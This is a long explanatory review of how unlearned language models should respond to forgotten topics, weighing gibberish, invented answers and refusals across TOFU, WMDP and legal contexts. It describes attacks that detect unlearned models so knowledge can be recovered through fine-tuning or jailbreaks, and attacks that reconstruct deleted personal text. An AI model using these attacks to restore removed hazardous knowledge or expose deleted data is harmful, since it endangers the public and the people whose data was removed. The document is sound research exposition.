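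Detection from text also depended on the training examples. When Chen and colleagues trained the RMU classifiers only on replies to WMDP questions, accuracy was above 91% on new WMDP questions but only 52% to 61% on the other two sources. An outsider who has seen only examples of the gibberish, and doesn't know which topics to ask about, would therefore learn little from ordinary conversation about whether a model had unlearned anything.

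Unlearning is easier to detect with access to the model's internals. Chen and colleagues trained another set of classifiers on the activations from which the model computes its logits. For RMU, these were at least 98% accurate for every model and every kind of prompt, including the MMLU questions, on which classifiers trained only on text had reached 53.7% for Zephyr-7B. Classifiers trained on the activations of Zephyr-7B, Qwen2.5-14B or Yi-34B also reached between 75% and 99% on the other models, but the one trained on Llama-3.1-8B did no better than 58%. So anyone who downloads an open model has a fair chance of detecting the unlearning even if the text gives no sign of it.

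All of these experiments compare the unlearned model with the original, but the criterion requires comparing it with a retrained model. A model retrained without texts on dangerous biology would also answer WMDP questions differently from the original, and a classifier could presumably learn the difference. The classifier's high accuracy on those questions shows that unlearning changed the replies, which was the aim. The perplexity shift is better evidence of failure, since a retrained model should still write fluently about a subject it knows little about. The results on unrelated questions also count against the methods, because a retrained model should answer those questions much as the original does.

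Chen and colleagues consider detection dangerous because it lets an attacker identify which open models have undergone unlearning. The attacker could then spend money on further training or jailbreaks to recover the removed knowledge from those models, instead of trying every available model.

### Which topic, and which text

Finding the forgotten topic is harder than noticing that something is wrong, because the outsider has to ask the right question. Chen and colleagues tested a limited version of this task. They took a model known to have undergone unlearning and tried to separate forget prompts from unrelated ones. Using four statistics of the model's next-token probabilities, including entropy and the difference from the original model's predictions, they classified more than 70% of the prompts correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

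The entropies show that gibberish can come from two opposite conditions. On WMDP questions, Zephyr-7B's entropy was 1.96 before unlearning, 3.88 after RMU and 0.001 after NPO. RMU had left the model unsure what to write, while NPO had made it almost completely certain of a meaningless token. On MMLU questions RMU hardly changed the entropy, which went from 3.37 to 3.48, so an outsider who can see token probabilities can look for topics on which the uncertainty jumps. (For Qwen2.5-14B, the published NPO values equal the original model's values in every column. This looks like a copying error, since the classifier told the two versions apart almost perfectly.)

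*FUMA*, a Stanford student project by Mou, Deepak and colleagues, tested models that still wrote plausible replies after unlearning. The students made Llama-2-7B forget a single question, usually by gradient difference, and then tried to pick that question out of a list of five. GPT-4, guessing from the model's answers, was right 22.5% of the time, against 20% for chance. With 101 models in the test, that difference is well within the noise. The students had also tried smaller models but set them aside because unlearning often made them collapse or become incoherent. The result fits the argument against gibberish, because GPT-4 could tell almost nothing about which question had been forgotten when the replies stayed fluent.

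The project's headline figure, 99% identification, holds in a narrower setting. The students did the unlearning with LoRA, which adds small extra layers to a model and trains only those. Their best attack measured how strongly each question affected the extra layers compared with the rest of the network. An attacker would need the model's weights and would have to know which layers were added. Using only the other layers, the attack found the right question 33% of the time, which is still above chance. A model can therefore produce fluent output and still have traces of the forgotten content in its weights.

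The usual membership test, which checks whether a text was in the training data, can give a misleading answer for an incoherent model. Suppose that models that have never seen a certain paragraph have a loss of about 3 per token on it, and models that have memorised it have a loss of about 0.5. Gradient ascent might raise the loss to 60, a level that Yao and colleagues recorded for their harmful answers. Because the test uses low loss as a sign of training, it would classify the paragraph as unseen. But a loss of 60 is far too high for a model that never saw the paragraph, so an auditor who knows about unlearning would conclude that the model had seen it and that somebody had then removed it.

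*CLEAR* (2024) makes this distinction explicit by describing an unlearning membership attack, which tests whether a model learned an example and then unlearned it or never saw it. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) describes a demanding test of this kind, called U-LiRA. The auditor trains comparison models, some of which learn and unlearn the example and some of which never see it, and estimates which group the audited model resembles. After ideal unlearning, the auditor should assign a probability of one half to each forgotten example having been learned and unlearned. Both leftover memory and excessive suppression would shift that probability.

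*Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* (2024) applies this approach to language models. Its stricter version of the audit, U-LiRA+, still detected unlearned texts with very high confidence. In a more realistic attack, the outsider can see the model's logits, knows its architecture and has similar data to practise on. That attack correctly identified more than 18% of the samples while keeping wrong guesses below 0.1%. Most samples went undetected at that threshold, but the attack would still expose someone whose medical history was among the 18%. These figures show that the methods fail to match the retrained model, but not how much of the mismatch is due to incoherence, because they do not separate texts that the model still partly retained from texts that it suppressed too strongly.

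Unlearning can also help an attacker who has both the old and the new version of a model. The attacker can compare the two to find out what the developer wanted to remove, as the conference abstract of *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* explains. In tests on Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, the attack reconstructed much of the deleted text. After gradient ascent, the reconstructions had ROUGE-L scores of 81 and 75 out of 100 on two sets of synthetic personal data, compared with 64 and 70 after NPO. The gradient ascent scores were the highest of the four unlearning methods on both sets. Any deletion probably leaks some information this way, since a model retrained without the text would also differ from the old version. This leakage is a particular concern for open models, because the developer can't recall copies of the old version.

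### Objections to the standard

Kurmanji and colleagues report two technical criticisms of using a retrained model as the reference. Thudi and colleagues proved that training on two datasets with no examples in common can produce arbitrarily similar weights, so having a retrained model's weights doesn't prove that a developer deleted anything. Goel and colleagues added that retraining can produce different models depending on settings such as the learning rate, so a good unlearning method might score lower for failing to match one particular retrained model.

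Both criticisms are sound, but neither gives much reason to count incoherent output as success. The first is about what matching a retrained model would prove, and an incoherent model doesn't match one. The second is a good reason to compare an unlearned model with a range of retrained models instead of one. Retrained models might give different answers about whether Ilse Varrow grew up in Oslo or Lisbon, but hardly any would answer with a string of prepositions. Uncertainty about how a retrained model would answer matters far more in judging a fluent fabrication, which may or may not fall within the range.

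One practical objection is that most large systems have no retrained model to compare against, and nobody is going to pay for one. Yoon and colleagues reply that a goal can be right even if it is hard to reach. They recommend that researchers use the best available substitute and say what it is, such as a checkpoint saved before the model saw the forget set, or a smaller retraining experiment. When researchers have added the forget set in a later round of training, as in TOFU, they can repeat just that round without it. A simpler check for gross incoherence is to ask the model about invented people, or real ones too obscure to appear in its data, and see whether it writes sentences. If it does so for every unfamiliar name except the forgotten one, the developer can tell without a retrained model that it isn't treating that name as unfamiliar. Detecting smaller differences would still take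 a proper reference.

A retrained model may also produce output that nobody wants. It may generate false claims about a person because it lacks the true facts, or it may still give the forgotten answer because the same information appears elsewhere in the training data. Yoon and colleagues accept both outcomes, since their criterion requires only that the deleted data no longer influence the model. That position is consistent, but the criterion may not serve someone who requested deletion to stop a model from producing text about her. She might well prefer a refusal to a convincing falsehood. Yoon and colleagues would consider that preference legitimate but separate from removing the data's influence.

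A refusal can reveal what a model was made to forget, just as gibberish can. A model that declines to discuss one minor novelist but chats freely about every other has singled her out, and Yoon and colleagues note that a blanket refusal also departs from the retrained model's behavior. The criterion therefore doesn't support the common view that a polite refusal is automatically better than gibberish. However, a refusal can look routine if the model already declines to give personal details about any private individual. It is hard to think of a policy that would make "of of of of" look routine. Converting gibberish into "I don't know", as *BLADE* suggests, would help hide the unlearning only if the model gave the same reply about unfamiliar people in general.

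Secrecy matters much less when the removal is public. A developer that announces it has removed dangerous virology from a model has already told everyone that it altered the model and what it removed, so gibberish on virology questions reveals nothing new about either. Chen and colleagues' warning about attackers is also much weaker in this case, because the announcement would direct them to the model anyway. Kurmanji and colleagues make a related point about outdated data, where traces of the old material may not matter. The Streisand effect is a serious objection to incoherent output when the identity of the forgotten person or text is the secret, as it often is with personal data. Rejecting gibberish about announced hazardous knowledge would require a different reason.

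## The case that the user still needs a usable answer

A developer that announces a deletion no longer needs to hide it, but the announcement doesn't help a user who asks a question and gets gibberish back. WMDP's biosecurity questions include one about how a protein of the Epstein-Barr virus contributes to cancer. A medical student could easily ask the same thing, and an unreadable reply would be useless to her even though it leaks nothing. On this view, a forget prompt still comes from a user, and the developer should count incoherent output as a loss of usefulness like any other.

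Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024) argue in *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* that an unlearned model should at least give a plausible reply that fits the question, as any language model should when asked about a person it has never come across. The reply may be invented, but they count failure to produce one as lost utility. TOFU's own utility score would not reflect this loss because it covers only material outside the forget set.

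### Training on alternative answers

Mekala and colleagues attribute the gibberish to a lack of good example replies, since even NPO with a retain set doesn't show the model any for forget prompts. Their method, alternate preference optimization (AltPO), supplies those replies.

The original model writes the alternative answers. It receives a question, the true answer, and an instruction to write a plausible version with different facts. The researchers sampled five alternatives for each question. In TOFU, the father of the fictitious author Hsiao Yun-Hwa is a civil engineer and her mother is unemployed. The alternatives included a florist married to a renowned chef, and a dentist married to a financial adviser.

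Training then compares each alternative with the old answer. Let r_f be NPO's ratio r for the old answer (its current probability divided by its original one), and let r_a be the same ratio for the alternative. AltPO minimises the average of

(2/β) log(1 + (r_f / r_a)^β)

and adds ordinary training on the retain set. This is the NPO loss with r_f / r_a in place of r. NPO can reduce its loss only by making the old answer less likely. AltPO's loss also falls when an alternative becomes more likely, which gives the freed probability somewhere sensible to go. It doesn't strictly force the alternative up, since only the ratio matters and both answers could become less likely as long as the old one falls faster.

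Both halves of the comparison were necessary. When Mekala and colleagues trained on the alternatives without pushing down the old answers, 95% of the replies to forget prompts were plausible, but the model failed on TOFU's forget quality. This measure is a p-value from a test of whether the unlearned model differs from a retrained one, and anything above 0.05 counts as success. The model scored 2.5 × 10⁻¹², against 0.74 for full AltPO. A model can evidently learn to write "florist" and still assign probabilities to the true answer that a retrained model would not. When the researchers kept the alternatives but pushed the old answers down with plain gradient ascent, only 49% of the replies were plausible. Good examples therefore do not fully protect a model from gradient ascent, which has no limit on how far it pushes the old answers down.

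A model trained on the true biography may include some of it in the alternatives it generates, so the researchers also tried alternatives from a base Llama 2 model that had not been trained on TOFU. These worked about as well.

### Nonsense and changed names

Some replies from models trained with earlier methods were nonsense. When asked about the profession of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father, a model trained with NPO began its reply with "bHs she San's his el friend". A model trained to say "I don't know" answered a similar question with "hh alloof. hopefully." Other replies were readable but contradicted the question, often by changing the name of the person the user had asked about.

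Mekala and colleagues added two metrics to detect these failures. For Forget Utility, GPT-4o mini scores each reply to a forget prompt as 1 if it is coherent and consistent with the question, and 0 otherwise. For Cleanness Indistinguishability, a small classifier estimates the probability that each reply is not gibberish, and a statistical test compares these probabilities with those for a retrained model's replies. A low p-value indicates that the two models' replies differ in cleanness.

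They tested Llama 2 7B on the version of TOFU in which the model has to forget 10% of the authors. The figures are averages over three runs:

| Model | Forget Utility | Average cleanness | Cleanness test, p-value | Utility outside the forget set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 0.93 | below 0.001 | 0.62 |
| Retrained | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.0 | 0.62 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.003 | 0.35 |
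| GradDiff | 0.01 | 0.16 | below 0.001 | 0.64 |
| NPO with retain set | 0.20 | 0.72 | below 0.001 | 0.64 |
| Training towards "I don't know" | 0.65 | 0.68 | below 0.001 | 0.59 |
| AltPO | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.62 |

GradDiff best illustrates this argument. It scored slightly higher than the original model on the usual measure of utility, but only about 1% of its replies to forget prompts were usable.

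NPO's result is harder to reconcile with earlier work, because Zhang and colleagues had described its replies as mostly fluent fabrications when training included a retain set. The results differ partly because Forget Utility also penalises readable replies that don't fit the question. NPO's average cleanness was 0.72, so many of its failures were probably of that kind. But the size of the gap is uncertain, because another table in the same paper gives NPO a Forget Utility of 0.52 in what appears to be the same setting.

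Plain gradient ascent has a surprisingly good Forget Utility score of 0.97. Its forget quality was only 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, so the score is probably high because the search for good settings picked a run that had done little unlearning. When the same method had to remove 5% of the authors, its Forget Utility was 0.16, and on a newer three-billion-parameter Llama model it was zero.

The cleanness test is so sensitive that even the original model, whose replies are perfectly readable, fails it. A low p-value alone therefore doesn't show that a model writes gibberish. AltPO passed on Llama 2 but failed on the newer Llama model, where GPT-4o mini still judged 86% of its replies usable. Most of what AltPO lost on Llama 2 came from small changes to people's names, and Mekala and colleagues report that it never produced nonsense on that model.

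### Coherence as a requirement for hazardous knowledge

The writers a model has to forget in TOFU are invented and harmless, but Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024) make the same demand of a model that has to forget biological and cyber weapons. In *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, they say the model should lack the dangerous knowledge, keep its other abilities, resist attacks, and write coherent text even when someone asks about the erased subject. They call the last criterion "seamlessness", and they object that RMU doesn't specify what the model should do instead of producing the erased knowledge.

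Their method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), does specify it. Like CUT, it compares how the original model behaves as a novice and as an expert, but it works on output probabilities instead of activations. Let c₊ be an opening sentence that attributes the text to a novice in bioweapons and c₋ one that attributes it to an expert. The target distribution for a text X is

P_erased(X) ∝ P(X) · (P(X | c₊) / P(X | c₋))^η

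where P is the original model's probability and η sets the strength of the change. Suppose only two words can come next, a technical term with probability 0.6 and an everyday word with 0.4. The expert opening makes these 0.75 and 0.25, and the novice opening makes them 0.3 and 0.7. With η = 1, the target gives the technical term 0.18 and the everyday word 0.82. The model learns to match this target on dangerous texts and to match its original predictions on safe ones.

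Gandikota and colleagues used η = 500. Taken literally, that value multiplies a word's weight by about 145 if the word is 1% more likely after the novice opening than after the expert opening. At that strength, the original probabilities, which keep sentences grammatical, hardly matter. This may be why smaller models still became incoherent with this objective alone.

Without a fluency step, ELM's version of Zephyr-7B produced gibberish on the erased subjects, so the researchers added one. They start with a sentence that calls the subject harmful and proposes something more fun, and have the original model continue it under the target distribution. They then train the new model on those continuations. They report that two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, did not need this step.

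They measured seamlessness by reverse perplexity. The unlearned model writes up to 500 tokens in reply to a WMDP question, and a separate model, Llama 3.1 8B, scores how predictable the text is. Lower is supposed to be better:

| Model | Original | RMU | ELM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 6.0 | 24.8 | 10.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 10.5 | 29.9 | 15.3 |
| Llama3-8B | 9.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 3.6 | 3.0 | 7.4 |

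The first two rows support the claim that ELM writes more fluently than RMU, though less fluently than the original model. In the third row, RMU gives Llama3-8B a lower perplexity than the original, but it also cut the model's accuracy on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, from 62% to 40%, and its conversation score from 5.6 to 3.9. It is hard to believe that the damaged model wrote better prose than the original, so a low perplexity does not establish that the text is good. The same caution applies to ELM's 4.5 on that model. In the last row, RMU also has a lower perplexity than ELM, although it removed much less of the biosecurity knowledge.

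ELM's replies can also be fluent without being usable. When asked about the Epstein-Barr protein, the unlearned model suggested a more carefree subject, confused the virus with computer viruses and ended with a comment about looking forward to a video game. It answered a question about a relapsing infection with a first-person complaint about herpes and twelve-step programmes. Gandikota and colleagues acknowledge that the text "sometimes lacks semantic coherence". These replies contain little dangerous information and most of their sentences are grammatical, but the medical student would learn nothing from them. A plain statement that the model cannot discuss the subject would help her more.

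### Why perplexity and word overlap mislead

Perplexity is the exponential of a text's average loss per token. If the scoring model gives every token a probability of 0.75, the perplexity is 1/0.75, or 1.33. Ordinary prose scores much higher because its words are harder to predict. When a model repeats one word, its output becomes very predictable after the first few repetitions, so the perplexity approaches the minimum of 1. Mekala and colleagues tried reverse perplexity as a test for nonsense but dropped it for this reason, after finding it unreliable when a model always picks its most likely next token.

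Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ReLearn*, a different group from the developers of *OBLIVIATE*, show how large the error can be. They made Llama 2 7B forget private details about people in KnowUnDo, a set of questions and answers that GPT-4 had generated. They then measured the replies to forget prompts in several ways, including fluency and relevance scores from 1 to 5 that GPT-4o assigned:

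| Model | Forgetting rate | Perplexity | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.02 | 8.60 | 4.90 | 4.74 |
| Gradient ascent with retain set | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| NPO with retain set | 0.99 | 1.46 | 1.12 | 1.09 |
| ReLearn | 0.88 | 13.23 | 4.94 | 4.10 |

Gradient ascent produced the best text by perplexity, and ReLearn produced the worst. GPT-4o ranked them in the opposite order and gave gradient ascent close to the minimum fluency score.

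Readable text can also get a very bad perplexity score. On TOFU, a version of NPO that keeps the model's predictions on the retain set close to the original model's had an average perplexity of more than a billion, but GPT-4o rated the fluency of its output at 3.76. A few bizarre replies probably account for the high average.

ROUGE-L has a different weakness, since it counts every word equally. Xu and colleagues point out that it therefore depends on the length and phrasing of a reply. If the reference answer is "Ilse Varrow grew up in Bergen", the invented reply "Ilse Varrow grew up in Lisbon" reproduces five of its six words in order and gets a recall score of 0.83. The single word "Bergen" reveals the forgotten fact but scores only 0.17, while gibberish gets the best possible score, zero.

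Xu and colleagues check a reply's content instead of word overlap. Their Knowledge Forgetting Rate counts a reply as forgotten if it contains few of the important names and facts, or if a separate model classifies it as contradicting the reference answer. Their Knowledge Retention Rate, for questions the model should still answer, counts replies that contain enough of the facts and don't contradict the reference. This deals with the "Bergen" problem, but gibberish still gets a perfect forgetting rate, as the table shows, so the rate needs a separate measure of quality beside it.

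The ReLearn paper proposes a Linguistic Score, which combines perplexity with two measures of vocabulary that researchers have used to study language loss in Alzheimer's patients. The score is a harmonic mean, so one very low component pulls down the whole result. It worked well on KnowUnDo, where gradient ascent scored 0.03 and ReLearn scored 0.13, close to the original model's 0.15. On TOFU it failed in the same way as the old score. The NPO version with the enormous perplexity scored about two billionths, far below the 0.02 for gradient ascent's gibberish. GPT-4o's ratings are more believable here, and they agreed with those of three volunteers on KnowUnDo, who gave ReLearn 4.90 for fluency and gradient ascent 1.02.

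ReLearn trains the model in the ordinary way, without reversed training, on new question-answer pairs. A language model writes new versions of each question in the forget set and gives each one a deliberately vague answer, and a check rejects answers that might reveal something sensitive. When a user asks how fans can contact Priya Gupta, the trained model replies that they can use "conventional electronic communication channels" instead of giving her email address. The reply is coherent and, unlike a fabricated address, won't direct messages to a stranger, but it gives the user little help. ReLearn trades some forgetting for this coherence, since 12% of its replies did not count as forgotten, compared with none for gradient ascent.

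### Joining erasure with a refusal

A refusal avoids both gibberish and made-up answers, but refusal alone leaves the knowledge in the model. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishable Deletion*, therefore try to combine refusal with erasure.

Their method relies on a quantity called free energy, which they compute from the logits z_v of all the words v in the vocabulary:

E = −T log Σ exp(z_v / T)

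where T is a positive setting. Large logits give low energy, which Yang and colleagues interpret as a sign that the model has a confident answer. Training raises the energy on forget-set text above one limit and keeps the energy on retain-set text below another. Both limits come from the original model. For the forget set, the limit is the energy the model would have if only the less favoured half of its vocabulary remained.

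When the trained model answers a question, the system averages the highest energies in the reply. If the average exceeds a threshold, the system discards the reply and shows the user a random refusal from a list. *BLADE* had suggested replacing meaningless tokens in much the same way, and this method provides a specific signal for when to do it.

In a TOFU test where Llama 3.1 8B was trained to forget 10% of the authors, a language model rated replies to prompts about those authors for fluency, relevance, correctness and invented content. The combined scores were 0.26 for RMU, 0.39 for GradDiff, 1.01 for NPO, 7.28 for training towards standard refusals and 8.68 for the new method. The new method scored 9.55 on erasure, while the others scored between 6.1 and 7.0.

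The score of 8.68 is weak evidence of what the unlearned model writes. The system recognised every forgotten question, so the judge presumably read only the prepared refusals. That is fair if the user's experience is what matters, since the user sees only the refusal. But the raw output may still be gibberish, because Yang and colleagues designed the training to remove confident answers and included no term to encourage readable ones on forget prompts. The original model, which knew the answers, scored only 6.14, so the judge seems to rate a polite refusal above an ordinary reply to these questions.

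Energy is also an imperfect sign of knowledge. Adding the same number to every logit changes the energy but not the probabilities, so a model could in principle meet the training goal without changing its answers. The erasure score is evidence that this did not happen in these tests, because it includes the model's probabilities for reworded versions of the forgotten answers.

### Inventing an answer or declining to give one

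The researchers who want coherent output agree that fragments are a bad reply, but they differ over what should replace them. Mekala and colleagues accept an invented answer. Yao and colleagues, who had accepted gibberish, object to invention and write that it is "better to not give answers than to give incorrect answers". They were criticizing a method by Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich that trains a model on replacement text about Harry Potter. When asked who Harry Potter is, such a model might reply that he is an actor, a writer or a director. Since Yao and colleagues also used unlearning to reduce false answers, creating new ones would work against their aim.

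Their principle is a good argument against fabrication, and a refusal satisfies it just as well as gibberish does. The two positions are compatible on refusals, because the judge for Forget Utility is told to accept a coherent refusal. The instructions include "I don't know about that" as an example of a reply that deserves full marks.

However, an invented answer also gets full marks on Forget Utility, because the score measures whether a reply is plausible. A user who wants to know where Ilse Varrow grew up is no better off with a plausible wrong town than with gibberish. She may be worse off, since she can see that gibberish is useless but can't tell that Lisbon is wrong. If the reason for rejecting incoherent output is that the user needs something usable, the same reason favours an honest "I don't know" over a fabrication.

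One technical advantage of fabrication is that an invented answer resembles what the model would have written anyway, so training needs to change the model less. Mekala and colleagues argue that "I don't know" gave poor results in their experiments because a fixed reply is so unlike the model's normal answers that learning it takes drastic changes to the weights. But training a model to refuse doesn't always damage its output. When their model had to forget only 1% of the authors, every reply from the "I don't know" method was usable, compared with 83% for AltPO. The refusal-trained model of Yang and colleagues also kept good language quality on the larger task, although it forgot less than most of the other methods.

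Training a model to make up answers about forgotten content can also lead it to make up answers about content it should remember. RWKU, a benchmark of real, famous people, includes a method similar to AltPO but without training on a retain set. According to Mekala and colleagues, this method encouraged the model to invent facts about people it was supposed to remember, and they added retain-set training to AltPO partly to prevent this. Refusals can also extend to content the model should remember, but a user will at least notice that the model has declined to answer.

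Mekala and colleagues are aware of the risk of misinformation. A model trained on one alternative answer per question learns to repeat it with confidence, and training on several makes it less sure. The average probability the model gave its own replies fell from 0.87 with one alternative to 0.78 with five and 0.65 with ten, compared with 0.89 for a retrained model. The researchers suggest that a developer could then filter out low-confidence replies. The user would still need some reply, most obviously a refusal. The filter would also have to distinguish a confidence of 0.78 from the model's confidence in true answers, which may not be easy. In their limitations section, the researchers leave open whether an unlearned model should decline or behave like a retrained one, and advise developers to adjust the model's behaviour after unlearning.

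### When the person is real

Nobody is hurt if a model gives Hsiao Yun-Hwa the wrong parents, because she doesn't exist. Suppose instead that Ilse Varrow, a living novelist, has asked a developer to remove her biography, and a user asks the model where she grew up. If the model says "Lisbon", it is wrong, but the error probably does her little harm.

The next user works for a publisher that is considering signing her, and asks why she left her previous publisher. The true answer in the forget set is that the firm closed. Under AltPO, the developer would prompt the original model for a plausible answer with different facts, and one natural result is that the firm dropped her for plagiarism. The published instruction doesn't rule that out. The developer would then train the model to make this false accusation more likely, even though she had asked for the model to give less information about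 her.

A retrained model might have guessed the same thing by accident because it lacked the data, but the developer would be more responsible for AltPO's error, having generated the sentence about a named person and chosen it as a training target. Sampling five alternatives would make the model less certain of any one of them, but it could also produce five false stories about her instead of one.

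For Varrow, even gibberish would be better than this, because the publisher would learn nothing and would have to ask someone else. "I don't know why she left" would have the same effect and also be clear to the reader. A vague reply in the style of ReLearn, such as "Writers change publishers for many reasons", would be nearly as safe.

A developer who still wanted invented answers could use ReLearn's check to reject any damaging alternatives. The check would have to be strict, because whether a false statement is damaging can depend on who reads it. For example, "She grew up in Lisbon" seems harmless, but it could cause her trouble if an official compared it with the birthplace on her visa application.

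## The view that the standard depends on the purpose

Some researchers reject a single standard for unlearned models and derive the standard from the reason for the deletion. A wrong birthplace, for example, can matter a great deal to a living novelist but hardly concerns a developer who wants to remove instructions for making a weapon. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that most studies judge what a model remembers by its output, "yet disagree on the criteria for judging these outputs". *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) notes that privacy, copyright and safety often have slightly different objectives.

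### How wrong a classifier should be

Kurmanji and colleagues, who work on image classifiers, say they are the first to argue that the meaning of forgetting depends on the application. A developer removing a bias wants the highest possible error on the forget set, because the model should no longer predict the labels it learned there. When a person asks a developer to delete her photographs, the model's error on them should be only as high as that of a model retrained without them, because a higher error could reveal that they had been in the training data.

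They also study the removal of mislabelled data, where the main measure is accuracy on new images. In one experiment, they swapped the labels of 50 images from each of two classes and trained a network on the data. On 200 new images from those classes, the network mistook one class for the other 92 times. Retraining without the mislabelled images reduced this to about 18, and their own unlearning method reduced it to about 20. By the same reasoning, gibberish would not count as success when a language model has to unlearn a false statement, because the developer wants the true answer instead.

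Their method, SCRUB, trains a copy of the original network. Let d be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two networks' predicted probabilities for an image, which is zero when they agree and grows as they differ. SCRUB minimises

α · (average d on the retain set) + γ · (average loss on the retain set) − (average d on the forget set)

where α and γ set the weight of the retain-set terms. The forget-set term has no limit, just like the loss in gradient ascent, so SCRUB tends to produce a very high error on the forget set. That suits the removal of a bias but can expose a person who wanted privacy.

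For privacy, Kurmanji and colleagues add a step called rewinding. They save a checkpoint after each pass through the data. They also set aside images that the network never trained on, of the same kind as those in the forget set. If the forget set contains only cats, so does the held-out set. When training ends, they measure the final network's error on the held-out images and go back to the checkpoint whose error on the forget set is closest to it. For example, if the final network gets 25% of the held-out cats wrong, and the saved checkpoints got 5%, 22% and 60% of the forgotten cats wrong, they choose the checkpoint at 22%. They use the held-out error as the target because the network can recognise a held-out cat only by generalising from other images, and a network retrained without the forget set would have to recognise a forgotten cat the same way.

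They tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, by making a network forget 100 images from one class. An attacker then tried to tell from the network's loss whether an image had been forgotten or had never been in the training data. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Network | Error on the forget set | Attacker's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 65.3% |
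| SCRUB | 71.7% | 78.0% |
| SCRUB with rewinding | 19.3% | 58.7% |
| Retrained | 29.3% | 54.0% |

Without rewinding, SCRUB made the forgotten images easier to identify than they had been before any unlearning. For a developer who wanted privacy, aiming for maximum error was therefore worse, on this measure, than leaving the network alone. Rewinding brought the attacker's accuracy most of the way down to the retrained network's, although the error on the forget set varied widely across the three runs. Rewinding showed no benefit when a larger network had to forget only ten images. The attacker was right 61% of the time with rewinding and 56% without, a difference well within the variation between runs.

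The two standards don't conflict when the forget set contains every image of a class, because a network retrained without those images gets them all wrong too, as Golatkar and colleagues found.

### From classifiers to language models

A classifier that makes a mistake still outputs one of its classes. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that unlearning may change which label a classifier gives but generally doesn't change the set of possible labels, whereas a generative model has a vastly larger range of outputs. "The highest possible error" is therefore ambiguous for a language model. A fluent falsehood and a string of prepositions are both completely wrong, and the classifier experiments give no reason to prefer either.

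Rewinding would also need comparable text that the model was not trained on. Such text can be found for news articles, and *H2DF* sets its target loss in a similar way. But it is hard to say what text would be comparable to everything a model has learned about dangerous pathogens.

*Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) sorts the purposes of unlearning in language models into two groups. Access revocation covers private and copyrighted data, which the owner wants back, perhaps with proof. Model correction covers toxic, outdated or dangerous material. Liu thinks developers can be more lenient about correction, because the law doesn't usually require it and people readily deploy models that seem safe enough without a formal guarantee.

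Liu also proposes different measures for different purposes. An evaluator might check whether the model repeats personal details word for word, or use a toxicity classifier to score toxic speech. Gibberish would probably do well on both measures. But Kurmanji and colleagues would reject it when the goal is privacy, because conspicuously bad results can reveal which data was deleted. So people who agree that the standard depends on the purpose can still disagree about which standard a given purpose requires.

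### Privacy

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have companies correct inaccurate data about them (Article 16) and erase their data (Article 17). In the law review article *Forget Me Not?*, Hutson, Whitney and Conrad (2026) take erasure to imply that a person's data should no longer affect a model's output. In their view, a model equivalent to one retrained without the data would satisfy both the letter and the spirit of the right to erasure.

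It is less clear that the law reaches this far. According to Bogen and colleagues, lawyers still debate whether Article 17 applies to trained models at all, and a deletion request may have nothing to do with suppressing output. If the duty covers only the data and its influence on the weights, neither a fluent reply nor an incoherent one shows that the developer has met it.

If the duty does extend to output, it is still unclear how complete the forgetting must be. Hutson and colleagues write that data protection authorities have not yet given definitive guidance. They can imagine regulators accepting a reasonable effort, meaning that the developer used the best available methods and the model no longer predictably outputs the person's information. They also think regulators would probably find a breach if the model could still produce the person's exact home address. A model that writes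 gibberish whenever someone asks for the address might pass this test, since it doesn't require readable replies, but the model would fail if a reworded question produced the address.

The duty to correct inaccurate data counts against fabricated answers. Hutson and colleagues explain that a language model has no single field to edit, so correcting it often means training it on the true information. They leave open whether a developer breaches the duty if the model keeps repeating a false statement. Suppose a developer erases Ilse Varrow's home town by training the model to say she comes from Lisbon. She could ask for a correction, but the correct answer is the fact she wanted erased. Gibberish would contain no false statement about her to correct.

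A model retrained without a person's records can still harm her by revealing private information. Bogen and colleagues describe such a model, whose training data still includes the records of similar people. A user who supplies that person's address and a few other public details about her may get an accurate guess about her health.

A visible deletion may itself be a harm, depending partly on what people infer from it. If the model discusses every novelist except Varrow, a prospective publisher may suspect she has something to hide. Hutson and colleagues say the goals of privacy law include protecting people from reputational and relational harm, which gives her complaint some legal basis. But there is no guidance on how complete forgetting must be, so a regulator might not treat the visible gap as a breach.

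Hiding deletions also has a drawback. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) warns that someone could misuse a very effective removal method to suppress legitimate information or make a model's behaviour less transparent. A politician might, for example, describe an old corruption case as a private matter, and voters could not notice the deletion if it left no trace in the model's replies. Article 17 has exceptions for the public interest, but somebody has to apply them. The paper recommends that developers consider whether a removal request is legitimate and keep records that an auditor can examine. Those records could stay confidential, so a developer could show them to a regulator without exposing Varrow to the public.

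### Copyright

United States copyright law protects original expression, such as a particular paragraph, but not the facts or ideas in it. Bogen and colleagues explain that courts ask whether a suspected copy is "substantially similar" to the original in expression. A row of blank lines doesn't resemble a page of a novel, so incoherent output passes this test. The reader's complaint is about quality, which copyright law gives the novelist no claim over when the text doesn't copy her work.

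For this purpose, Yao and colleagues had good reason to accept unreadable strings in place of passages from Harry Potter. They used BLEU, a score that counts the words and word sequences shared with the real text. It is cruder than the legal test of substantial similarity, which is subjective, and Bogen and colleagues doubt that any formula could capture that test across different works. A close imitation can have little word-for-word overlap and still infringe. A low BLEU score is therefore weak evidence that a fluent continuation is lawful, but gibberish would pass almost any version of the legal test.

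Unlearning that produces gibberish can also suppress more than copyright requires. A user who asks who wrote a novel, or what happens in its second chapter, is mostly asking for facts. If unlearning breaks those replies too, the developer has given up lawful and useful answers in order to stop the model from reciting paragraphs. The novelist may not welcome this either, since readers can't discover her book through a model that can't discuss it.

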